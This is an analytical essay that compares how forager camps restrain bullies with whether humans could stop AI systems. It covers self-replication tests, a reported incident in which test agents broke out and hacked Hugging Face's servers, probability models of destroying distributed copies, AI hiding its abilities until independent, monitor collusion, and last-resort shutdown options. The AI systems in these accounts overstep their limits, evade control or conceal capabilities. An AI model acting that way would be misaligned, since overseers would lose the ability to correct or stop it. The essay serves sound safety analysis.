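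| 200,000 years | Schöningen spears | Hunting, possibly by throwing |
| 60,000 years | South African arrow tips | Hunting with poison, and probably with bows |
| 50,000 years | Shanidar 3 | Wounding of a person, possibly by throwing |
| 31,000 years | Maisières-Canal points | Hunting with spear-throwers |
| 27,000–36,000 years | Grimaldi child | Wounding of a person with a pointed weapon |
| 13,000 years | Jebel Sahaba cemetery | Killing of many people, often with projectiles |

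Proposed dates for the end of dominant males also vary widely. Bingham ties the change to throwing and clubbing about two million years ago. Wrangham thinks groups have been executing aggressive men for at least 300,000 years. Gintis and colleagues give no single date, but they emphasize meat sharing. They cite cut marks on animal bones as evidence that people relied heavily on large game from about 250,000 years ago, and that a single butcher divided each carcass from about 200,000 years ago. They also warn that cut marks may be a poor guide to how people shared meat, and that sharing may have begun much earlier, with cooking.

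Humans had some weapon at each of these dates, so the timeline doesn't show which is right. But bows and poison cannot have started a change that took place 200,000 or more years ago, unless they are far older than any find suggests. An explanation that puts the start of equality that early therefore has to rely on stones, clubs and wooden spears, while one that requires a weapon as effective as the Hadza bow has to put it much later.

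Male apes fight with long canine teeth, so smaller canines may be a sign that males fought less, or fought differently. If weapons caused this change, canines should have shrunk after usable weapons appeared. But Gen Suwa and colleagues reported in 2021 that *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a possible human ancestor that lived 4.4 million years ago, already had male and female canines almost as similar in size as those of modern people. The oldest known stone tools were made about a million years later. Either males had become less aggressive for some other reason, or they were already using sticks and stones that left no trace. The second explanation would fit the theory, but there is no evidence for it.

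Long canines disappeared while males were still much bigger than females. Gintis and colleagues estimate that *Australopithecus* and *Homo habilis* males weighed just under 100 pounds and females about 75, a larger gap than in people today. It is not obvious whether the loss of long canines, the later narrowing of the size gap, or neither marks the end of dominance.

### The age of the ambush

All these dates concern attacks from a distance, but hominins could crush a sleeping rival's skull with a stone before they evolved a shoulder suited to throwing. Stone tools go back more than three million years, and Gintis and colleagues note that *Homo habilis* carried stones as far as ten kilometres, whereas chimpanzees carry them a few hundred metres at most.

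Other conditions, such as sleeping on the ground, may have arrived later. *Homo erectus* may already have slept there, since it had short arms and climbed poorly, but Gintis and colleagues think this became safe only with fire. They date fire firmly to about 800,000 years ago in Israel and 400,000 in Europe, and expect earlier dates from Africa. To plan a killing together, people also have to be able to talk about someone who is absent. Gintis and colleagues place the origin of language before 700,000 years ago, largely on indirect evidence from throat and ear bones.

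If these figures are right, a group could have agreed to kill a sleeping bully at least 700,000 years ago, long before the oldest known spear. The dates therefore neither contradict nor support the ambush version of the theory. It is compatible with an early loss of dominance, a late one or none, and no archaeological evidence about projectiles could refute it.

Archaeologists cannot tell from finds when dominance ended because, as Gintis and colleagues put it, "social structure leaves no direct marks in the earth". The closest evidence comes from graves. At Sunghir in Russia, about 34,000 years ago, people buried two children with some ten thousand ivory beads, which must have taken years to make. Some archaeologists take this as evidence of inherited rank, since the children were too young to have earned such honours. But a grieving camp with no ruler might have done the same, and the beads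 cannot show whether anyone could give an order that others had to obey.

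## The argument that AI systems escape this vulnerability

Regardless of when humans became able to kill one another easily, their bodies were part of the reason. A man has one body, in one place. He has to sleep, and nobody can bring him back to life. He also lives among people much like himself, whose weapons can kill him as easily as they kill an antelope.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that law and morality rest on similar facts. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that nobody can dominate others for long without help, because even the strongest must sleep. He added that this could have been otherwise, since some animals have shells that protect them almost completely from their own species, and some men might have been far stronger than the rest and needed less sleep. Such men would gain a lot from aggression and little from restraint.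 Punishment would fail because the wrongdoers might be stronger than everyone who upheld the rules, and the weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get. Hart's real example was relations between states, whose unequal strength had for centuries made organised sanctions impossible.

The argument about AI considers software instead of Hart's strong men. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are stored numbers that people can copy like any other file. Each running copy is called an instance. If a system can run in many places and restart after a shutdown, the threat of attack may not restrain it the way it restrains a forager.

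### Foragers and Hobbes in writing about AI

Few writers on AI make the comparison with foragers, but the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks does in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Drawing on Boehm's account of the levelling effect of weapons and the reverse dominance hierarchy, he suggests that AI systems, with human help, could form a similar coalition against any system that seeks power. He acknowledges that effective ways of destroying AI systems may be hard to find if the systems are robust, which would weaken his proposal. He does not identify which of the conditions that make humans killable would not hold for AI systems.

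*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) considers it very plausible that Hobbes's claim of equality applies to artificial agents, since some could have identical abilities. Because Hobbes thought equality led to distrust, the paper expects agents to cooperate better once designers add one that is much more powerful than the rest. Such an agent might well stop the others from fighting, but in the forager theory it is the danger, and something else would have to restrain it.

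In *Dangerous Science*, Risse reads Hobbes as saying that people have good reason to acknowledge each other as equals for the sake of peace, not that they have equal abilities. On this reading, people could have reason to treat each other as equals even if their abilities differed greatly. But that reason is strongest for someone who could be hurt in a quarrel, so a system that nobody can hurt might have little reason to acknowledge anyone as an equal.

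The argument from copying is usually traced to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which does not rely on evidence about foragers. Bostrom listed ease of copying among the advantages of digital minds, and noted that a group of copies could share a single goal and so avoid many of the disagreements that slow human groups.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models a world in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and always benefits from having more, it ends up with all the resources. But the model does not allow coalitions, and by the same rule the strongest human could have taken everything before the AI arrived. Strong men in forager camps cannot do this, so to take everything, an AI would have to be safe from groups as well as stronger than any individual.

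*Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (2008) includes coalitions in its model. Equality becomes unstable in that model when individuals differ much more in fighting ability and Lanchester's square law no longer applies, so that numbers matter less. An AI system that attackers cannot reach might create both conditions, because they could not all strike it at once.

### What copying, backup and guarded hardware change

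| What makes a forager killable | What changes this for software | What could still stop the software |
|---|---|---|
| He is in one place | Instances run in several places | Cutting off something they all need |
| Death is final | Someone keeps a copy of the weights | Erasing every copy, or denying it hardware |
| Others can get close to him | Guards, locks or distance | People inside, or those who supply power and parts |
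| He sleeps | Software needs no rest | An operator who pauses it |
| His neighbours are armed equals | Few people control the hardware | Those few people |

An ambush is much less useful against a distributed system because the system does not depend on a single place. The people who killed /Twi had to find one man, whereas attackers would have to find every instance of the system. Unless they struck every instance at once, the remaining ones might detect the attack and move.

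However, spreading a system out protects it only if its parts can work alone. A distributed system can also consist of parts in different places that need one another. If it has ten such parts and fails when it loses any one of them, attackers who target all ten, with a 50% chance of disabling each, will stop it 99.9% of the time.

Anyone with a backup of an AI system's weights and suitable hardware can restart the system after it is destroyed, although it will lack whatever the lost instance had learned since the last backup. This could also make an attack more dangerous. Foragers who kill a bully may have to fear his brothers, but people who shut down a hostile AI system might have to fear the same system if someone restores it along with a record of who attacked it. However, a person or another program has to load the backup before the system can run again.

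Guards and physical distance protect an AI system's hardware from attackers, much as guards and walls protected human rulers. A computer in a locked building is harder to reach than a sleeping neighbour, and one in orbit would be harder still. But the guards work for the building's owner, so they don't protect the system from the owner. Hardware also needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts, so attackers may be able to stop a machine without approaching it.

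AI systems' lack of sleep probably matters less than it seems. A chatbot instance computes nothing while it waits for its next request, so it is less able to notice an attack than a sleeping chimpanzee is. Another program would have to monitor for attacks.

### A hundred copies

If attackers find and destroy each copy with probability 0.95, independently of the others, their chance of removing all *n* copies is 0.95ⁿ. If every copy instead depends on one power supply or provider that the attackers can cut off with probability 0.9, their chance of disabling all the copies is 0.9 for any *n*.

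| Number of copies | Chance of removing all, if attackers must find each one | Chance of stopping all, if they share one supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |

If attackers have a 95% chance of destroying each copy of an AI system, they will miss five out of a hundred copies on average, and a single survivor may be enough to make more. To have a 95% chance of destroying all hundred, they would have to succeed against each copy about 99.95% of the time.

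When copies share supplies, the chance of stopping them all depends on the number of separate supplies rather than the number of copies. If a hundred copies are divided among ten providers, and attackers can cut off each provider independently with probability 0.9, the chance of stopping every copy is 35%. A few hidden copies also lower the attackers' chances considerably. If 95 copies share one supply and five run elsewhere, where attackers must find each one at the original odds, the chance of stopping all hundred is about 70%.

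Cutting the power stops an AI system's running instances but leaves its weights on disk. This is more like knocking a man unconscious than killing him, because the system can run again unless the attackers keep the power off or erase the files.

Copies can also share a weakness. If an attack has a 95% chance of working on every copy and a 5% chance of working on none, a hundred copies are no safer than one. But the first attack may warn the remaining copies and make them harder to find. The probabilities here are invented, and the real ones depend on how many copies exist outside their owners' control and what those copies need to keep running.

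### What would count as killing an AI system

A forager's body, memories and plans all end when he dies, but their equivalents in an AI system can end separately. People might shut down one instance, shut down every instance, or erase every copy of the weights. They might also retrain the model, which leaves a working system with different behaviour.

Which of these would deter a system depends on its goals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, without making claims about its inner life. Deleting an instance deters only a system that values that instance in this sense. Bostrom argued that software that can easily duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve a particular copy, but would have a strong reason to keep its goals from changing.

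For example, suppose an instance is working on a long task, and another instance with the same notes will take over if it stops. Deleting the first instance would delay the task by a few minutes, but retraining the model might mean that nobody finishes it. For a system that cares only about the task, retraining would be closer to death than deletion would.

In a forager camp, killing a bully removes him and frightens others. Deleting an AI system also removes it, whatever its goals are, provided that people can erase every copy. But deletion may not deter other systems, because they may not fear it. This is a serious problem for an AI version of the killability theory, which relies mostly on fear. Without that fear, people would have to remove every system that tries to dominate.

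Copying also makes it harder to say who the offender is. The foragers Kelly describes punish a killer but spare his family. If one instance of a model causes harm, the others might do the same in the same situation because they have the same weights. Shutting them down too could be a sensible precaution, even if they have done nothing wrong.

### The owner's power to delete

In one respect, AI systems can be much easier to kill than foragers. An owner who controls every copy of a model can delete it without risking injury. He doesn't need allies or surprise, and no relatives will try to avenge it.

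But the power to delete a model belongs to its owner and a few of his employees, whereas in a forager camp every man can threaten every other. This power may keep the model under control, but it doesn't make anyone equal, so the owner is more like a slave owner on the Northwest Coast than like a camp restraining a bully.

Mohseni uses a model of bargaining to show why it matters who holds such power. If an AI needs something that several identical groups can supply, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as computing power. In one computed example, a small group with this kind of control stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent of humans, even if the AI does not care about people. Everyone else needs the AI to care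 about them much earlier. Whether the small group will treat the others well is, in Mohseni's words, "the alignment question, asked of people". (Alignment here is the degree to which an AI cares about human welfare.)

AI could also help protect its owners from being killed. Unlike Maquinna, a ruler guarded by obedient machines would not have to fear his own men, although he would depend on whoever built and maintained the machines.

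### Costs other than death

People might restrain an AI system by taking away its computing power, its access to other computers or its money, much as foragers shun a man instead of killing him. Even a system with many copies may need these things.

*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind by Pierucci and colleagues, who also invoke Hobbes. They argue that an AI agent can easily fake obedience to rules inside its own reasoning, and that nobody can check whether it is sincere. They would therefore rely on external rules that limit what the agent can do and penalize misconduct. Foragers restrain a bully in much the same way, without needing to know what he wants.

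Mohseni's model indicates how large the costs would have to be. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Let *x* be the share that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI could produce a fraction θ of its full output without human help, and humans could destroy a fraction γ of that full output if bargaining failed. An AI that does not care about humans keeps 1 − *x* of its output if it gives them their share, and θ − γ if it refuses to deal. It will therefore agree only if 1 − *x* > θ − γ, which means that

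*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

The term 1 − θ is the AI's dependence on humans, and γ is the damage humans can do to it. Gintis and colleagues argue that two similar causes, mutual dependence and weapons, ended the rule of dominant males.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so humans need a fifth of them. Suppose also that a fifth is enough to keep people working.

| AI's output without humans (θ) | Damage humans can do (γ) | Most the AI would give up | Enough for humans? |
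|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 40% | Yes |
| 95% | 10% | 15% | No |
| 95% | 1% | 6% | No |
| 100% | 25% | 25% | Yes |

In the third row, the AI has become ten times as capable, but humans can still do only the same total damage, so the damage is a smaller fraction of its output. In the last row, the AI needs nothing from humans and holds back only because they can hurt it. This is the closest case to a bully who restrains himself because his neighbours have bows.

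Humans might get less than the AI is willing to give up. A strong enough bargainer would give them only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have if the talks failed, whichever is more. Mohseni also assumes without proof that, as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on humans and their threats will matter less. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, the dependence may never end.

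Giving AI systems property might also deter misconduct, since they would have something to lose. Mohseni discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein to let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they and humans could profit from repeated trade. But Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

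### AI systems policing one another

If humans cannot restrain an AI system, other AI systems might be able to. Hendrycks proposes a coalition of AI systems, which he calls an AI Leviathan after Hobbes's name for the common power that keeps the peace. The coalition resembles a forager camp more than control by an owner does, because many members would jointly restrain any one of them. He warns that it would be useless if one system became stronger than all the rest combined, and that power is often highly concentrated.

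Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a power-seeking AI system will face better defences than those of 2021, and that other AI systems may strengthen those defences. It may also have to compete with other power-seeking systems, though he notes that they might cooperate instead.

Mohseni models a population in which some AI systems leave a share of resources to humans and others keep everything. Systems that keep more resources spread faster, so the selfish systems take over unless the expected punishment exceeds the share that the others leave to humans. The expected punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by the share of resources that monitors remove.

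For example, suppose the generous systems give humans 20%, and monitors catch half of the selfish ones and take 80% of what they have. The expected punishment is 40%, which is enough to stop selfish systems from spreading while they are rare. But if the monitors come from the same population, monitoring weakens as the share of selfish systems grows. At these values, the selfish systems take over once they make up more than half of the population. If monitors catch only 30% at the start, the tipping point falls to one in six. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing the monitors from outside the population they watch.

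An experiment with AI agents also suggests that mutual enforcement can fail over time. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes a simulated farming economy in which agents based on language models grew hops or barley and had to trade to make beer. All the agents in a population started with the same principles, which the researchers then allowed to drift. Populations whose principles required agents to enforce good behaviour stayed aligned for longer, but their alignment eventually collapsed. This is a very simple test, and the agents were not trying to stop a system from taking power.

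Copies of an AI system pose a further problem because they may side with one another. A bully needs loyal friends to hold off a camp, but a system that can start more instances of itself may not need to recruit allies. However, the copies may not be loyal to each other, since they can have different instructions and work for different people. An instance whose task is to catch misconduct might report another.

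### When only one side can be killed

Humans will still have one body each and need sleep, so if AI systems escape these conditions, the vulnerability could become one-sided. Hobbes's argument that the weakest can kill the strongest would then hold among humans, but not between humans and AI systems.

Software would still need a way to hurt people, such as machines it controls or people willing to act for it. If it had one, humans might be in the position of Hart's weak men. Hart also pointed out that a society can last while denying basic protection to some of its members, as slave-owning societies did.

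Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that humans cannot count on negotiation in such a position, because it generally works only when both sides gain enough from cooperating. They compare advanced AI agents to an invasive species, since developers design them to do what humans have traditionally done. Mohseni adds that even a peaceful agreement can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. Each side will accept any deal it prefers to a breakdown in talks, and humans could lose land or energy they already had if talks broke down.

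An AI that neither needs nor fears humans might still leave them enough resources if it cares about them. In Mohseni's model, a more capable AI has to care more. If humans need a fifth of the resources, the AI has to give their welfare at least 24% of the weight in its decisions when its capability is 1, 76% when it is 10 and 97% when it is 100. These percentages depend on the units the model uses to measure each side's gains, and they assume that the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing while human needs stay the same.

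Matthew Barnett, whose objection Mohseni discusses, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This may be true if the AI can get everything it wants without using anything humans own. The argument is less reassuring if the AI competes with humans for land and energy, since it could leave them worse off just by outbidding them.

The prospect of becoming the weaker side could lead to conflict. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it no longer has to. Humans may therefore stop developing more capable AI while they still can, even if both sides would have gained from continuing. Hobbes gave a similar reason why people who fear their neighbours strike first.

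This also gives a capable AI, whether or not it cares about people, a reason to hide its abilities if it expects people to stop it when they find out. Hendrycks quotes Boehm's remark that predatory people "usually don't dare to express their predatory tendencies". A forager who hides his ambitions remains killable, so the camp can act when he shows them. An AI system that hid its abilities until it no longer depended on people might by then be too hard to stop.

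## What tests, incidents and infrastructure show about stopping AI systems

The killability theory holds only if nearly every man in the camp can stop a bully with little effort or risk and little harm to others. Whether people can stop an AI system on similar terms depends largely on where its weights are and who controls the computers that run it. A company can shut down a model that exists only on its own servers, but nobody can once thousands of strangers have downloaded it. Both company-hosted and downloadable models are in wide use. All reported cases of AI systems spreading to new computers by themselves have so far occurred in tests.

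### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models on the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. These include passing a financial service's identity checks, buying computing power and installing a model on new hardware. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 sets of such tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

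The AI Security Institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and many use simulated banks and cloud providers. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new hardware and keeping access to it. A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage undetected. A model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The Institute therefore uses the tests mainly to identify models that probably cannot replicate, since a model that passes them all might still fail in a real attempt. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the Institute had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

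In May 2026 Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working copy of a model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen.

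| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies made | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from its first machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave it a single instruction at the start. However, the researchers had supplied the machines, directed each copy to the next one, and ended the chain themselves.

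Real servers usually have defences that the test servers lacked, and few machines on the internet have the powerful chips the models need. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable.

This obstacle matters because a population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. That takes about 17 attempts at a success rate of 6% and two at 81%. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. Copies could therefore multiply much faster than defenders removed them if suitable servers were easy to find. But the population would die out even at the 81% rate if each copy could find only one such server, so the shortage of suitable hardware may currently do more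 than detection to prevent such a spread.

The shortage may not last. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* describes research published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The research found that models small enough to run on modest hardware could already do many of the steps in self-replication. In simplified tests, stronger models completed all of them, particularly on poorly secured devices such as smart appliances and Android TVs. A model that fits on such a device will probably be much less capable than one that needs a data center, but removing every copy could mean clearing far more devices.

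### Weights that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so these models can spread without copying themselves. The developers can later remove the files from a website, but not from the computers of people who already have them. The AI Security Institute points out that developers also cannot repair flaws in those copies, and that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals.

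In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts models for public use, so defenders who deleted every copy on the attacked servers would still have left the public one.

Open weights resemble hunting weapons in one way, which is that no single company can keep them from everyone else. People could use them to find weaknesses in their own computers before a hostile system did. How useful they are for this depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Defenders with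 open models would still be at a disadvantage against the newest closed ones. If the gap stays this small, open models, which nobody can recall, will also match today's closed models at hacking in well under a year.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A closed model should be easier to stop, because one company controls it. But in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers without OpenAI knowing. The incident is evidence of how long an owner can take to notice a problem, and what it can do afterwards. It shows little about how a system would behave if it were trying to avoid shutdown, because OpenAI's technical report concluded that the agents were trying to solve the cybersecurity tests they had been set.

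Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings and the later shutdown therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

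According to that account, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June. They traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared software server, OpenAI took the server offline, then resumed the tests two days later. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

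Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, after a new alert. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so.

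OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. On 20 July it blocked the test from running, disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it.

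On 29 July, however, nine days after its first countermeasures, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running inside the company. Copies on other people's computers would be much harder to find. Stopping an agent also does not remove what it leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems by using material that earlier agents had stored there.

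Hugging Face could cancel its stolen credentials and repair its servers, but only OpenAI could switch off the attacking agents. In a forager camp, by contrast, a bully's victim can shoot him.

OpenAI paused more of its own work in the following months. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and a delay to its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI paused further training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. These pauses are good evidence that the company could still halt its own systems when it chose to, but much weaker evidence that anyone else could have made it do so.

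### A few very large buildings

Developers train their largest models in a small number of huge data centers. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the computers at each site can use. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, partly from satellite images. In November 2026 it ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

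Frontier AI data centers are hard to hide and impossible to move. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts their cost in the tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest can go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but slow for replacing a destroyed site in a crisis.

A data center's owner can switch off its computers. A power company can cut its electricity, but large data centers usually have backup generators and some have their own gas turbines. Withdrawing the staff would take longer to have an effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faults unexpectedly interrupted the work about once every three hours for 54 days. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and people had to intervene substantially only three times. A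 data center without technicians would gradually lose chips, but it might keep running for some time.

This concentration does more to limit training than to limit the use of finished models. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, an older site, had the computing power of 200,000 H100s (a common type of AI chip) in February 2025. The larger Qwen model in the replication tests needs two H100s, so that one site could have held about 100,000 copies, but anyone with two such chips could run a copy elsewhere. The most capable closed models need more hardware, but their developers can still spread copies over many sites. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the sites Epoch tracks held only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Closing all of them would badly disrupt training but leave plenty of hardware to run existing models.

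Closing a data center is also a crude way to stop one model, because it stops everything else customers run there. Few people have the power to do it. Epoch lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, so SpaceXAI, a competitor of Anthropic, could probably stop the work there, but the people who live nearby could not.

### Last-resort options

Switching off known buildings would not be enough to stop a hostile AI system that had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do in that case, alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens humanity and can survive without human maintenance.

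| Option | What it would take | Harm to people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the ground, which send out pulses that damage electronics | 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States | Loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield the computers inside them |
| Shutting down the internet | Control of most major network operators, or of the servers that translate website names into addresses | Disruption of finance, industry and public safety | The AI might find other routes, and its copies would survive |
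| Software that uses up the AI's computing power, or finds and deletes its copies | Programs that can spread as widely as the AI | The programs might themselves get out of control | Nobody knows whether they would work |

The first two options would harm nearly everyone to reach one target. An internet shutdown would also force people to hunt for the AI's remaining copies without the internet, while an AI that kept its own connections could still coordinate those copies. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links.

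Software that deletes the AI's copies is the most targeted option, and the closest to a forager camp acting together against a bully. Its users would have an advantage because they could give it whole data centers, while the hostile system would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But software strong enough to defeat such an opponent might need so much independence that people could no longer control it. Vermeer considers this tradeoff a serious problem and concludes that prevention matters most.

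His pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide, which no present system is known to have done. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center. He thinks such measures would probably be better than a nuclear pulse when people can identify specific targets.

Identifying the target can be difficult. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could decide how other countries should respond. Hugging Face and OpenAI faced a small version of this problem in July, when neither knew at first that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. People in a forager camp usually know who is bullying them, except when they suspect sorcery.

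### States that threaten one another's projects

A threat could work before any system has spread. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who also proposed the coalition of AI systems, argued with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to disable its project. The rivals could begin by spying on the project and secretly sabotaging its training, and go as far as attacking its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also proposed tracking advanced chips and protecting model weights from theft, to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other groups that are harder to deter.

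Of the measures here, this is the closest to the killability theory, because everyone who might seek dominance knows that others can easily stop the attempt. It threatens governments, which have a great deal to lose, rather than software, which the prospect of deletion may not deter. Large data centers make the threat more believable because they are expensive, visible and hard to defend.

Only a few states could attack an AI project, and the risk would depend on the method. Secret sabotage might carry little risk, whereas bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. If the project had backups elsewhere, an attack might only delay it.

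States would also have to notice a dangerous project in time. Inc. Russia reports that the leaders of the AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026, warning that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn late what the models can do. A government that expects to find out too late has a reason to attack early, as in Hobbes's account of mistrust. Its rival has a reason to hide its computers or spread them out, which would make the next threat less effective.

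### Laws that require a way to shut systems down

A legal order to switch off a system takes far fewer resources than an attack and is more precise, provided that the developer can obey it. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This is a sensible protection against a faulty product, but it does not ensure that anyone could stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

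California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to halt training and shut down every copy under their control. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would have needed a way to cut off a customer's models. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, since switching off a model that hospitals or power companies rely on can cause harm even when nothing resists the shutdown.

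The developer's duty covered only copies it controlled, not weights that other people had downloaded. Extending the duty to those copies would have required developers to do something they cannot do, and might have stopped them from releasing weights at all.

RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a survey of 24 American specialists in early 2025. They were generally not hopeful about the 11 kinds of legal and policy measures they assessed, and became more sceptical over three rounds. The survey measured opinion, so it cannot show whether a shutdown law would work. Such a law would give ordinary people a say in stopping a system, but only through a regulator or a court, and only if the company that controls the system complies.
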